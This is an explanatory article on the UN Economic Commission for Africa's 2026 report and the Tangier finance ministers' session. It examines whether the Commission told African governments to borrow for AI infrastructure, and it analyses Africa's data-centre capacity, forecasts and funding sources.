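# The UN Economic Commission for Africa's 2026 call to finance AI infrastructure

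## What is the Economic Commission for Africa, and what did it publish in April 2026?

The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA, or the Commission) is the UN's regional economic body for Africa, based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. On 2 April 2026, at a meeting of African finance ministers in Tangier, Morocco, it launched its *Economic Report on Africa 2026*, subtitled "Growth through innovation". The report examines what the Commission calls frontier technologies, and what they could do for economies that have grown mainly by adding workers and capital, and hardly at all by using them more productively. These technologies include artificial intelligence (AI), the Internet of things (machines and everyday objects that send data over a network), biotechnology and clean energy.

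News coverage narrowed this to how to fund AI. Reuters summarized it in *UN tells Africa borrow, boost revenue, to fund AI push* as a call for African countries to borrow, raise more revenue at home, and draw on pension and sovereign wealth funds to build the infrastructure that an AI boom requires. A day later, Semafor's *Africa 'needs capital' to reap AI boom* (2026) left out borrowing and emphasized capital from domestic markets.

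### A body that advises

The UN's Economic and Social Council set up the Commission in 1958. It is one of five UN regional commissions and has 54 member states. Its name refers to both the member governments, which meet once a year, and a permanent secretariat of UN staff, who do the research. The UN Secretary-General appoints the head of the secretariat, the Executive Secretary. Claver Gatete held that post at the time of the Tangier meeting.

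The Commission's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1994) allow it to carry out studies, collect statistics, advise governments that want advice and make recommendations to them directly. It may not take action with respect to any country without that government's agreement, so its recommendations are not binding. Its administrative budget comes from UN funds. Lending is not among its listed functions, which is the main practical difference between the Commission and the World Bank or the African Development Bank. Both banks sent representatives to Tangier.

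The Commission's *About ECA* page lists three functions: bringing governments together, acting as a think tank, and giving policy advice to individual countries. The 2026 report is part of its think-tank work. A finance minister who follows the report's advice has to find the money outside the Commission and is accountable at home for any debt.

### The Tangier session

The ministers meet as the Conference of African Ministers of Finance, Planning and Economic Development, which Capital Ethiopia (2026) describes as the Commission's principal policy-making organ. Its fifty-eighth session ran from 28 March to 3 April 2026. Government experts met first, from 28 to 30 March, and sent draft resolutions to the ministers. Mama Keita, one of the Commission's two Deputy Executive Secretaries, opened the experts' meeting and warned that the continent's growth would depend less on accumulating resources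 and more on innovation, data and technology (Keita, 2026, *CoM 2026, Committee of Experts*). On 1 April, Morocco and the Commission held a separate ministerial meeting on domestic resource mobilisation, which means raising more public money at home.

The ministers met on 2 and 3 April, in person and online. The Commission's official record, the *Report of the Conference of African Ministers of Finance* (2026), lists 39 of the 54 members as present. Nadia Fettah, Morocco's finance minister, opened the proceedings. The other opening speakers were Gatete, Mahamoud Ali Youssouf (chair of the African Union Commission), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (head of the World Trade Organization) and Annalena Baerbock (president of the UN General Assembly). Youssouf's remarks were the closest to the later headlines. He said that data centres and AI needed major investment while a significant share of African capital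 stayed invested abroad, and he wanted institutions and incentives to bring it back.

Stephen Karingi, who directs the Commission's division for macroeconomic policy, finance and governance, then launched the 2026 report. Most of his presentation was about productivity, poverty and the slow movement of workers out of low-productivity activities. According to the Commission's conference newsletter, *Bulletin 3* (2026), he also made a case for cooperation on data centres, saying that they are very expensive to build and that countries might explore sharing them and the power to run them.

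A round table discussed data centres at more length. Its panel included ministers from Botswana, Mozambique and Tanzania, Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo, and Adil El Youssefi, an executive of the African company Cassava Technologies, which sells data-centre space. El Youssefi said that Africa needed ten times its present capacity. He may well be right, but Cassava stands to gain if governments agree.

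### Which document is which

Several texts on the same theme came out of the session. Some of them share whole sentences, and they carry different weight.

The full report is the secretariat's own study and combines statistical analysis with case studies. The Commission released it on 2 April, and Karingi presented it to the ministers, who discussed its theme but did not adopt the report as their own.

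In a short executive summary accompanying the *Economic Report on Africa 2026*, the Commission condenses its advice into eight recommendations: better governance of the technologies, partnerships, more research and entrepreneurship, strategic plans, education and skills, infrastructure, reform of the international financing system, and measures to reduce investors' risk. Data centres fall under infrastructure, along with 5G networks, science parks and charging stations for electric vehicles.

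The issues paper, *Growth through innovation* (2025), is a 14-page official document that the secretariat wrote for the ministers to read beforehand. It is dated 21 December 2025 and was reissued on 19 February 2026. Hanan Morsy, the Commission's chief economist, introduced it at Tangier. It draws on the main report, which was unpublished when the paper first came out, and ends with a list of questions for discussion. The four-page concept note for *Round table 1* (2026) covers the same theme and is easy to mistake for the issues paper.

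The ministerial statement is the political text, which the ministers adopted unanimously at Tangier after amending the Commission's draft. That draft is still online. The final version has 60 numbered paragraphs and is annexed to the official record of the session, along with three resolutions. Two cover the Commission's budget and internal organisation. The other, resolution 2026/2, concerns energy for digital infrastructure. In it, the ministers invite the Commission to work out how much energy Africa's data centres will need, and call on development banks to increase financing for energy and data-centre projects together.

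Only the statement and the resolutions represent governments' positions, and the ministers were more careful than the secretariat. In the issues paper, the secretariat wrote that governments should class broadband and data centres with utilities such as water and energy, to prioritise "public investment and subsidies". The ministers kept the idea of planning digital infrastructure alongside other core sectors, but replaced "subsidies" with "targeted public support", and only "where appropriate".

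The figures also differ between documents. The concept note puts Africa's average growth between 2000 and 2024 at 3.5% a year, taken from the 2026 report, while the ministerial statement gives 4.2%, taken from the UN's trade and development body. In its press release of 9 March, *Forthcoming economic report calls for innovation-driven growth* (2026), the Commission attributed a growth forecast of 4.3% for 2026 to the report, but the executive summary gives 4.0%. These differences don't change the argument about AI, but a number quoted from "the UN report" may come from any of these documents.

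### Data centres, ordinary and AI

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data, along with the power supply, backup generators, cooling equipment and network links that keep them running continuously. When a customer checks a mobile-money balance or a tax office looks up a return, a computer in a data centre usually handles the request. The ministers are interested in data centres because under 1% of the world's total are in Africa.

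Operators usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts, the electrical power it can draw at any one moment. The energy it uses over time is measured in megawatt-hours. A 10-megawatt site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 87,600 megawatt-hours.

An AI data centre uses different chips from an ordinary one. Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors, which handle many kinds of tasks, a few at a time. AI models rely largely on huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions, which specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), can do in parallel. These chips use far more power, and they work best packed close together because they constantly exchange results.

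Computers in a data centre sit in racks, metal cabinets roughly the size of a wardrobe. A rack of ordinary servers typically draws between 5 and 15 kilowatts, while a rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100. Before allowing for cooling, 10 megawatts would feed a thousand racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only a hundred at 100 kilowatts. Blowing cold air through the room can't remove the heat from racks that draw this much power, so AI sites usually run liquid through or alongside the chips. Converting an older data centre for AI therefore usually requires new wiring and cooling as well as new machines.

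The industry calls a site of this kind an "AI factory". El Youssefi said a small one needs about 10 to 20 megawatts of power, day and night. "AI infrastructure" is a broader term that covers the data centres, specialised chips, electricity supply and network links that AI systems depend on.

How the chips are used matters as much as how many there are. Developers build a model by training it. They feed it vast quantities of text, images or other data, and computers repeatedly adjust billions of the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. No customer is waiting for an answer during training, so developers can do it wherever power is cheap and plentiful.

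Running a trained model is called inference. Each question to a chatbot or crop photograph sent in for diagnosis requires a new calculation. Each calculation is tiny compared with a training run, but they continue for as long as people use the model, and the total grows with the number of users. Distance also matters more than it does in training, because a distant data centre adds delay and users' data has to travel to it. ANI, in *AI infrastructure race will be won on power, edge and resilience* (2026), reported a World Economic Forum finding that demand for inference is growing far faster than demand for training, moving computing closer to users and sensitive data.

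Fine-tuning, a cheaper task that falls between the two, means training someone else's model a little further on local material. Thigo's wish at Tangier for AI models in African languages could mean fine-tuning or building a model from scratch, and the costs would be very different. A government that wants "AI infrastructure" has to decide which of these jobs it wants done before it can know how much to build.

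### The ways to pay

The funding sources in the news summaries differ in who provides the money, who has to be repaid, and who loses money if a project fails.

Tax revenue is the simplest source of funding. The government doesn't have to repay it, but money spent on a data centre cannot also pay for clinics or teachers. Some governments reserve a tax for a particular purpose. Ndaba Gaolathe, Botswana's vice-president and finance minister, told the round table that a 1% levy on mobile operators had paid for most of the country's rollout of digital infrastructure to villages and schools.

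A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The government receives a sum now, pays interest, and repays the sum on a fixed date. With a domestic bond, it borrows in its own currency, largely from local banks, insurers and pension funds, so a fall in the exchange rate doesn't increase what it owes in that currency. But interest rates may be high, and local businesses may find it harder to borrow because the government has taken up the available savings.

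Foreign-currency bonds, usually in dollars or euros, reach a much larger pool of international investors but carry currency risk. If a government owes $100 million when a dollar costs 100 units of local currency, the debt equals 10 billion units. If the local currency weakens to 125 to the dollar, the same debt equals 12.5 billion units, while the government still collects taxes in local currency.

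Development banks and donor governments provide most concessional loans, which have below-market interest rates or unusually long repayment periods. These loans are the cheapest debt a poor country can get, but they still have to be repaid, and the supply is limited.

Pension funds are pools of savings rather than a type of loan. They invest workers' contributions to pay pensions decades later. If a fund buys its government's bonds, the government is borrowing from it, so "borrow" and "tap pension funds" can describe the same transaction. If the fund buys shares in a data-centre company instead, public debt does not rise, and future pensioners bear the risk.

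A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from oil, gas or mineral income. Drawing on it creates no new debt, but it uses up savings that the state may have meant for a bad year or for later generations, or ties them up in a single project.

Blended finance combines public or donor money on easy terms with private money, so that private investors will accept a project they would otherwise refuse. If a $100 million project borrows entirely from private lenders at 12%, it pays $12 million a year in interest. If a development bank lends $30 million of that at 2%, the yearly interest falls to $9 million. In resolution 2026/2 the ministers also named two tools that reduce private investors' risk rather than the project's interest rate. With first-loss capital, the public investor agrees to absorb losses before anyone else. If it holds $20 million of the $100 million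 and the project recovers only $80 million, the private investors get all their money back and the public investor gets nothing. With a partial risk guarantee, a government or development bank promises to cover part of a lender's loss if certain things go wrong. The guarantee may cost the guarantor nothing for years, until the borrower defaults and the lender makes a claim.

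## Does the report tell governments to borrow?

The report does so only in part. It advises governments to raise money on financial markets, among other things, and they mostly do that by selling bonds, so a government that followed the advice would probably end up borrowing. But "borrow" is the journalists' word and appears in none of the sentences that Reuters and Semafor quoted from the report. In other texts from the same weeks, the Commission warned about the cost of existing debt and put more weight on tax, private investors and guarantees.

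### What the journalists quoted

The word "borrow" in the headline and opening sentence of the Reuters article was Reuters' own. The article quoted the Commission as writing that "public budgets alone will not suffice", then paraphrased it as saying that governments must strengthen tax collection and tap financial markets, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and blended finance. The reporter presumably used "borrow" as shorthand for tapping financial markets.

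The report can naturally be read as telling governments to borrow, but that is not the only reading. A state-owned telecoms company can raise money on the markets by selling shares, and it never has to repay that money. A private data-centre operator can sell its own bonds, which don't add to the government's debt unless the government guarantees them.

Semafor seems to have used the same passage, since both outlets quoted the phrase "an economic and sovereignty challenge" about Africa's small share of the world's data centres. Semafor's account did not mention borrowing. It said governments should set aside more of their budgets and draw on pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and blended finance.

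None of these quotations appears in the executive summary, so they must come from the full report. Neither outlet gave the chapter or the surrounding paragraphs, so the passage could be about what a finance ministry should do or about how a whole country, including its companies, can raise money. The abstract on the Commission's page for the report refers to "investment needs" but not how to meet them. Another part of the report could contain a plainer call to borrow.

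The wording became stronger as the story spread. In Ghana, MyJoyOnline ran Reuters' opening sentence unchanged. allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution As UN Urges Borrowing* changed "borrow" to "increased borrowing", although its quotations on money and infrastructure were the same ones Reuters had used. Later in April, Jantio (2026) wrote in *Beyond Borrowing* that the Commission wanted governments to "expand borrowing". Both phrases go further than "borrow", because a government can borrow for a data centre and still reduce its total debt if it borrows less for other things. None of the published quotations calls for more debt overall.

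Roger Jantio, who runs the investment firm Sterling Merchant Finance, welcomed the call but argued that governments should work out how AI projects will earn money and grow before raising finance. Otherwise they risk borrowing for infrastructure that earns too little to justify the cost. He also wanted private investors like himself involved in designing projects from the start. His objection is serious for any plan that begins with a list of funding sources, but it applies less well to the 2026 report as a whole, where funding was one topic among many.

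### What the Commission wrote about debt

The texts list different sources of money. Only the full report, as the journalists described it, includes pension and sovereign wealth funds.

| Text | Debt and markets | Pension and sovereign wealth funds | Sharing risk with investors | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 report, as Reuters paraphrased it | Financial markets | Yes | Blended finance | Stronger collection |
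| Executive summary | Innovation bonds, regional credit lines | No | Blended finance, loan guarantees | Global tax reform, tax incentives |
| Issues paper | Bank loans to small firms | No | Blended finance, portfolio guarantees | Tax credits for research |
| Ministerial statement | Bank loans to small firms | No | Blended finance, portfolio guarantees | Digital tax collection, tax credits for research |
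| Resolution 2026/2 | Local capital markets | No | Blended finance, partial risk guarantees, first-loss capital | None |

Two of the instruments in the executive summary, innovation bonds and credit lines, are forms of debt. The issuer of an innovation bond sets the money aside for research, new technology or young companies. A credit line lets a borrower draw money from a lender when needed, up to an agreed limit. The Commission therefore does not object to borrowing as such. It did not say who would borrow, and it described the purpose only as channelling money into "high-productivity sectors".

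Claver Gatete, the Commission's head, was more specific a week before the launch, in *Africa needs a decisive pivot towards innovation-led growth* (Gatete, 2026). He explained that banks usually lend against collateral, which is property they can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. A young technology company may have little to offer except software and ideas. To fill that gap, he proposed innovation bonds, regional credit lines, blended finance and public venture funds. Under these proposals, much of the money would go to companies, and a government might borrow to lend to them or invest in them. Gatete called for investment in data centres in a different paragraph and didn't say how to pay for them.

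The executive summary's one idea for financing data centres themselves is to invest in them jointly with power generation, so that the data centres are guaranteed buyers of the electricity.

The Commission was more negative about borrowing from abroad. It wrote in the summary that debt payments remained high and left governments with less to spend on development. It recommended changing the international rules for settling debts that governments cannot repay, rating governments' creditworthiness, and taxing income that crosses borders. All three affect how much governments need to borrow or how much interest they pay. Investors demand higher interest from a government with a poor credit rating, and a government that loses tax revenue to other countries has to borrow more to cover the same spending. The Commission expected reform to reduce "reliance on costly external borrowing".

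Gatete (2026) took a similar position in his speech to the ministers on the day of the launch, *Statement by Mr. Claver Gatete at the 58th Session of the Conference*, and did not ask them to borrow more. He said that rising debt payments and high borrowing costs were holding back investment in many countries. He wanted governments to choose better investments as well as make more of them. Financing was the last of his four priorities. Under it he listed domestic revenue, private investment, blended finance and debt-for-climate swaps, in which a creditor cancels or eases part of a debt and the government spends some of the savings on climate projects.

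The Commission published a separate study of public debt, the *Economic Governance Report*, at Tangier in the same week. According to the Commission's *Bulletin 2* (2026), Gamal Ibrahim, who heads its section on economic governance and public finance, said the study was about how governments manage debt, not how much they borrow. The researchers found that many governments were good at setting priorities and working out how much money they needed, but weaker at negotiating with lenders, finding a range of lenders, and checking what the borrowed money had achieved. The researchers advised governments to tie borrowing to productive investment and long-term development goals. This advice is probably the best guide to the Commission's position, which is to accept debt for projects that raise output, as long as someone checks that they do.

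At a side event on financing innovation, Hanan Morsy, the Commission's chief economist, said that Africa had plenty of ideas but lacked "long-term and appropriately structured finance". She wanted African development banks to go beyond lending and use guarantees, first-loss capital and joint financing to lower the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for taking a risk. Panellists agreed that the main difficulty was connecting existing capital to projects that investors could back. Haytham El Maayergi of the African Export-Import Bank said that banks and investors needed standardised products to invest in.

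The secretariat had given similar advice in the December issues paper, telling governments to strengthen their national development banks, use concessional money to make risky technology projects cheaper to finance, and set up portfolio guarantees. A portfolio guarantee covers a group of loans instead of a single one. Suppose a bank lends $10 million to 200 small companies, and a guarantor agrees to bear half of any losses. If $1 million is never repaid, the bank loses $500,000 and the guarantor pays the rest. With this protection, the bank may lend to companies it would otherwise have turned away.

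One stated aim of these measures was to "reduce fiscal burdens", which is hard to reconcile with heavy government borrowing. The secretariat also asked the ministers an open question about what innovative financing strategies could support investment in technology.

### What the ministers adopted

The closest thing to an open call for debt came in the first round table. According to the official record, participants described lack of finance as a primary obstacle and called for wider use of development bonds. The conference's recommendations from that discussion kept blended finance and public-private partnerships but left out bonds. The ministerial statement doesn't mention government borrowing.

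The ministers did ask governments, in paragraph 30, to regard the infrastructure behind frontier technologies as "an essential public good" and a strategic asset. Economists use "public good" for things like street lighting, where one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to shut anyone out. A data centre doesn't fit this definition, since the operator can turn customers away and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. The ministers seem to have meant an essential service that the state should secure. The same paragraph calls for public-private partnerships, so they did not mean that the state should pay for all of it.

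In paragraph 35, the ministers encouraged governments to attract private investment by strengthening national development banks and regulation, to ease the burden on public budgets. Paragraph 36 deals with blended finance and portfolio guarantees. Paragraph 47 covers joint investment plans for regional data centres and high-performance computing, so that countries could avoid the expense of building separate systems.

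Paragraph 48 concerns domestic revenue, including digital tax collection. Round-table participants reported that technology had already improved tax administration in their countries. Better collection can raise revenue without a new tax or loan, although the systems cost money to set up.

This paragraph also refers to a declaration from the meeting on domestic revenue that Morocco and the Commission held on 1 April. The Commission's *Draft ministerial statement* (2026) does not include this reference, so the ministers must have added it at Tangier. They invited governments to work towards the declaration's commitments but did not list those commitments in the statement.

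The meeting's theme was "Mobilising Domestic Resources: A Key Lever for Africa's Development". According to Frontier Africa Reports' *African Development Bank Group urges further action to increase domestic revenue*, Kevin Urama, the bank's chief economist, urged ministers to strengthen tax policy and administration, simplify their tax systems and draw revenue from a wider range of sources. The bank had 31 programmes supporting such work in 22 countries. Urama's advice reflects what the bank wanted, and the ministers' promises in the declaration may differ from it.

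The ministers also added a passage to the draft urging other states to lift unilateral sanctions, which they said had made it harder for some African countries to attract private capital and obtain international development finance. A longer list of possible lenders is of limited use to those countries while the sanctions remain.

In resolution 2026/2, the ministers asked development banks for guarantees and first-loss capital. They encouraged their own governments to strengthen local capital markets, where governments and companies sell bonds and shares, so that domestic savings could pay for long-term infrastructure. Since pension funds invest in such markets, this is the closest the ministers came to the report's list of funding sources. However, the clause is about building the markets, not selling any particular bond. The ministers also wanted better data on how infrastructure projects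 perform, because investors who cannot easily tell a risky project from a safe one may demand high returns from both.

On the day the session closed, the Commission summed up the discussions in terms almost opposite to the headline. Its *In Tangier, African finance ministers close 58th session* (2026) reported that ministers had stressed tax, private capital and a wider range of financing "to reduce reliance on debt-financed development". That phrase is the Commission's own and does not appear in the ministers' statement.

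### What force the texts have

The Commission can only advise, and the ministers chose their words with some care. In the issues paper, the secretariat wrote that governments "should" use blended finance, while the ministers invited governments to "consider" it. The secretariat wanted governments to pool resources and build regional data centres, and the ministers invited them to "explore and implement" joint plans. The ministers used the firmer "call upon" when they asked governments to raise more money at home and development banks to increase their financing. The banks can refuse, because they answer to their own shareholders and boards.

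The statement sets no sum of money, deadline or site for a data centre. Its only spending target with a number and a date is for research and development, which governments had already promised to raise to 1% of GDP by 2030. It also doesn't authorise any loan or budget. A finance minister who wanted to borrow for a data centre after the Tangier meeting would still need a willing lender and whatever approval national law requires.

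The texts may still be useful to such a minister, who can point to an agreed African position when asking a development bank for a guarantee. The ministers also asked the Commission's staff for regular updates on the initiatives in resolution 2026/2, including measurable outcomes, and for a framework for developing data centres and energy infrastructure together.

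## How much data-centre capacity does Africa have, and who is paying for more?

Africa has about 360 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, roughly 0.6% of the world's total, and companies are building another 238 megawatts. Private money, much of it foreign, appears to be funding most of the expansion, and development lenders have put in up to $2 billion since 2016. Officials and politicians have announced far larger sums since 2025, up to $60 billion, but most of that money has still only been proposed.

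### Where the "under 1%" figure comes from

The Commission gave the ministers at Tangier a vaguer figure. Its issues paper put Africa's share of the world's data centres at less than 1%, citing only a July 2025 post by an author called Hiedberg Insights on Medium, a website where anyone can publish. The Commission cited the same post in its draft of the ministerial statement, where it described the figure as a share of "the total number of data centres". When allAfrica and other outlets reported the figure in April, they credited it to the Commission.

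Another paper for the same meeting, the Commission's *Unleashing the Africa of the future* (2025), applies the figure to data-centre capacity instead. This concept note for a round table on data centres and sovereignty gives Africa less than 1% of the world's capacity, this time citing an article in the Nigerian online newspaper TheCable.

Counting data centres can give a very different result from adding up their capacity, because a room with a few racks counts as one data centre, and so does a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts.

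The claim of less than 1% is probably wrong if it refers to the number of data centres. In *Data Centers Could Provide the Catalyst Africa's Power Sector Needs*, NJ Ayuk (2025) gave a mid-2025 tally of 223 sites in Africa out of more than 11,800 worldwide, or about 1.9%. The article gives the share as 0.02%, presumably because someone calculated 0.019 and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. For 223 sites to be less than 1% of the total, the world would need more than 22,300 data centres, nearly twice as many as in this tally.

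The claim holds when measured by capacity. The Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, published an economic report on the sector in February 2026. According to *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026), the association put the continent's active capacity at 360 megawatts, or 0.6% of the world total. These figures imply a world total of about 60,000 megawatts.

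Figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank lead to the same total. Its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) forecasts 33 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide over two years, at a growth rate of 24.6% a year. Two years at that rate would add 55%, so the starting total must be about 60 gigawatts.

Mzekandaba's article also gives a global total of 5.5 gigawatts, which cannot be right. Africa's 360 megawatts would be 6.5% of that, more than ten times the share stated in the article. Either a decimal point is misplaced or the 5.5 gigawatts covers only some of the world's markets.

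Africa's share of capacity is lower than its share of sites because its data centres are small. They average 1.6 megawatts, compared with about 5 worldwide, and the typical African site is probably smaller than that average. The Commission's concept note cited an estimate that about 80 commercial sites of "tier III" standard or better had added around 300 megawatts. (Staff can service any part of a tier III site's power or cooling system without shutting down the computers.) The other 140 or so sites would then have about 60 megawatts in total, or less than half a megawatt each.

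The number of sites can also fall while the industry grows. Teraco's *Africa's data centres and cloud infrastructure* summarises a 2026 survey of sub-Saharan Africa's carrier-neutral data centres, which let customers choose their network company. The number of these centres fell from 75 to 72, but their total capacity rose, especially in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya.

Correcting the Commission's figure therefore makes the shortfall look worse. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *The megawatt and the token* (2026), puts Africa's share of the world's population at roughly 18%. At that share, Africa has about a quarter of a watt of data-centre capacity per person, against a world average of about 7 watts.

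These totals also don't separate AI capacity from ordinary capacity. Most African operators are designing sites so that they can add AI chips once customers ask for them, according to *The 0.6% Reality Check*, an account of the association's findings by the Nigerian operator Rack Centre. Baker McKenzie says such chips are scarce and expensive locally. Africa's share of the world's AI computing may therefore be well below 0.6%.

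### A few countries, and many empty halls

Ayuk's 223 sites are in 38 countries, which leaves 16 of the Commission's 54 member states without one. South Africa has 56, Kenya 19 and Nigeria 17, together 41% of the total.

Capacity is probably more concentrated than that. Baker McKenzie reported that the largest operator in South Africa alone had a load of nearly 190 megawatts in early 2026, more than half of the association's total for the continent. Yet according to the Commission's concept note, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa together have only 46% of installed capacity. Both figures can be right only if the two totals are defined very differently. The 46% looks more like a share of sites, since adding about ten data centres in Egypt to the 92 in the other three countries would give the four about that share of Ayuk's tally.

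For countries with no data centre, the ministers' idea of shared regional sites matters more than any continental average. A new campus in Johannesburg would raise Africa's share, but users in Chad would be no closer to a data centre.

The association estimates that only about a third of built capacity outside South Africa is live or fully fitted out, compared with 74% in South Africa (Wolfenden, 2026, *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment*). Most of the rest is in buildings where the operator has not yet installed all the power, cooling and racks that customers would need. If the association's total of 360 megawatts includes any of this unfinished space, the working capacity is lower.

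Operators say they deliberately build ahead of demand because they plan over 10 to 20 years, but demand has been slow to arrive. Africa Business' *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* describes banks, telecoms companies and public agencies that still keep their servers on their own premises and may take six months to several years to sign a contract. Household use is also low. *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) reports that only 28% of Africans use mobile internet, and that the average smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa uses 6.7 gigabytes of data a month, against 21.6 worldwide.

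This weakens the argument that Africa should build simply because its share is small. A government that borrowed to build ordinary data-centre space in a half-empty market might well end up with more empty space. The argument for AI sites is somewhat different, because an empty ordinary hall would need converting before it could be used for AI.

### What is being built, and why the share may not rise

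The association also counted 656 megawatts in planning. Together with the 360 megawatts active and 238 under construction, that makes 1,254 megawatts. Its forecast for 2030 is about 1,200, which leaves almost no room for cancelled or late projects.

Other forecasters measure different things. The McKinsey article *Building data centers for Africa's unique market dynamics* (Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much capacity customers will want. The market research firm Arizton lists projects at every stage, including those only announced, in *Africa Existing & Upcoming Data Center Portfolio*.

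| Estimate | What it covers | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Data Centres Association | Capacity | 360 MW | About 1,200 MW by 2030 |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Demand for capacity | About 400 MW | 1,500 to 2,200 MW by 2030 |
| African Energy Chamber, cited by Ayuk | Data centres' demand for power | About 1,300 MW, working back from its growth rate | 2,000 MW by 2030 |
| Arizton | 61 upcoming projects | None | About 2,460 MW of new capacity |
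| Baker McKenzie | South Africa only | Nearly 190 MW for the largest operator | Over 1,200 MW if expansion plans go ahead |

The African Energy Chamber, the industry group that Ayuk heads, starts from a figure more than three times as high as the association's, so it must be using a broader definition. It may be counting cooling and other equipment as well as computers.

The gap between the association's 894 megawatts of coming projects and Arizton's 2,460 is harder to explain, but announcements probably account for much of it. A company can announce a data centre before it has land, a grid connection, a customer or a loan. Baker McKenzie's figure for South Africa also suggests this, because the plans it describes would give that country alone as much capacity as the association expects for the whole continent. The 238 megawatts under construction is the safest estimate of the capacity Africa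 will soon add.

Africa's share of the world total may not rise even if operators complete everything on the association's list. Faith Waithaka, who chairs the association, said of the building boom, "This is not a catch-up cycle". Wolfenden reported that the association expects world capacity to quadruple by 2030 while Africa's triples. Quadrupling from 60 gigawatts would give 240, close to the 249 the African Energy Chamber expects. Africa's 1.2 gigawatts would be about 0.5% of that, slightly less than its share today.

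Most of the competition is in the United States, which already has about 45% of the world's capacity. Knight Frank expects 63% of the growth over the next two years to be in North America. It forecasts 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity around Ashburn, Virginia, in 2026 and 2027, nearly ten times Africa's current total. Baker McKenzie points out that Africa's expected total for 2030 is about the size of one large American AI campus.

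Africa can probably hold its 0.6% share of the world's data-centre capacity for the next two years. It needs about 200 megawatts of new capacity to do so while the world adds 33 gigawatts, and slightly more than that is under construction. Reaching 1% by 2030 would take about 2.4 gigawatts, twice the association's forecast, and companies would have to complete nearly all the projects on Arizton's list within four years. The tenfold increase that Adil El Youssefi of Cassava Technologies called for at Tangier would bring Africa to 3.6 gigawatts, or about 1.5% of the 2030 world total.

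For a finance minister setting a target, comparing supply with local demand is more useful than looking at Africa's share of the world total. That share falls whenever an American company opens a campus to train its next model, which does nothing to slow down a hospital's records system in Accra. If Jayaram and colleagues are right about demand and the association is right about supply, Africa will be between 300 and 1,000 megawatts short in 2030. The empty halls outside South Africa are a reason to suspect that the true figure is near the bottom of that range, though growth in AI use could push it up.

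### Who pays now

Private operators build data centres and rent out space in them. Some, such as Nxtra by Airtel, belong to telecoms groups, and others, such as Raxio, have private equity backers. Foreign data-centre companies are prominent in South Africa, where the American company Digital Realty owns Teraco, and Equinix and Vantage also have sites. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built their own facilities there.

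Aimuengheuwa reported the association's estimates that large cloud companies and technology investors have committed $2.5 billion to $4 billion over the past few years, and that development banks and similar public investors have supplied another $1.5 billion to $2 billion since 2016. Private equity, ordinary bank loans and state-owned investors have added to that total. Companies may not spend all the money they have committed, because they can slow down or drop projects.

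Baker McKenzie put the combined capital spending of the five largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. Cloud companies and technology investors have committed a total of at most 1% of that amount to Africa over several years.

At the association's global average of $11.3 million per megawatt for an ordinary data centre, the 238 megawatts under construction would cost about $2.7 billion, and the 656 in planning another $7.4 billion. African sites often cost more than this average, and AI sites cost much more. The total of about $10 billion is at the bottom of the $10 billion to $20 billion range that Jayaram and colleagues gave for the investment Africa needs by 2030. Even the full $20 billion would be less than 1% of the $3 trillion that Aimuengheuwa estimated would be invested in data centres worldwide over the next five years.

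According to Energy for Growth Hub's *Are data centers Africa's next big bet*, the US government's development finance agency invested $300 million in the operator Africa Data Centres, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, invested $250 million. If the association's estimate includes both investments, the company has received roughly a third of all development finance for African data centres since 2016. Development banks also finance the networks that data centres depend on. In late 2025 the World Bank approved $500 million for 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

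Governments have built data centres mainly for their own services and sensitive records. Aimuengheuwa lists Nigeria's Galaxy Backbone, national data centres in Ghana and Rwanda, and state-backed projects in Ethiopia and Togo. Government borrowing would apply most directly to sites like these. Much of the pipeline is commercial sites, where private companies already take the risk. Governments that borrowed to finance those sites would be entering that business themselves, unless they only offered guarantees or took a minority stake.

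### Projects with a site

The largest single project in these accounts is a 100-megawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, plan to build in Kenya's Naivasha geothermal zone for $1 billion. Its capacity would equal more than a quarter of what is now active in Africa. Ayuk still described the project as planned in December 2025, 19 months after the companies announced it, so the $1 billion is an announced figure and may not have been spent.

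Energy for Growth Hub reported that Equinix planned to invest $390 million in South Africa. Mzekandaba reported that President Cyril Ramaphosa expects companies to invest more than 50 billion rand (about $3 billion) in total in the country's data centres over three years. The state has not promised to provide the money.

Rack Centre's LGS2 site in Lagos is much smaller, but its first phase is running. The company designed the site for 12 megawatts in the long term. Its solar panels offset 43% of the first phase's load but would cover only 5.5% of the full 12 megawatts, which puts the current load at about 1.5 megawatts. Operators typically build this way when demand is uncertain, opening a small part first and spending the rest of the money as customers arrive. A government with a single large loan would find that harder, because it pays interest on the whole sum whether or not customers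 come.

### Funds without a site

The largest sum on offer is a proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund, part of the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence that African states adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. Aimuengheuwa wrote that the declaration "commits" the money, but named no contributor or payment in the article. The one concrete result Aimuengheuwa described is an Africa AI Council of seven technology ministers and eight independent members. The fund would be at least ten times the association's estimate of what technology investors and development lenders have together put into African data centres, so it is best read as an ambition.

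The African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and their partners launched a smaller plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. Eight months later, in October, UNDP sent a delegation to the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

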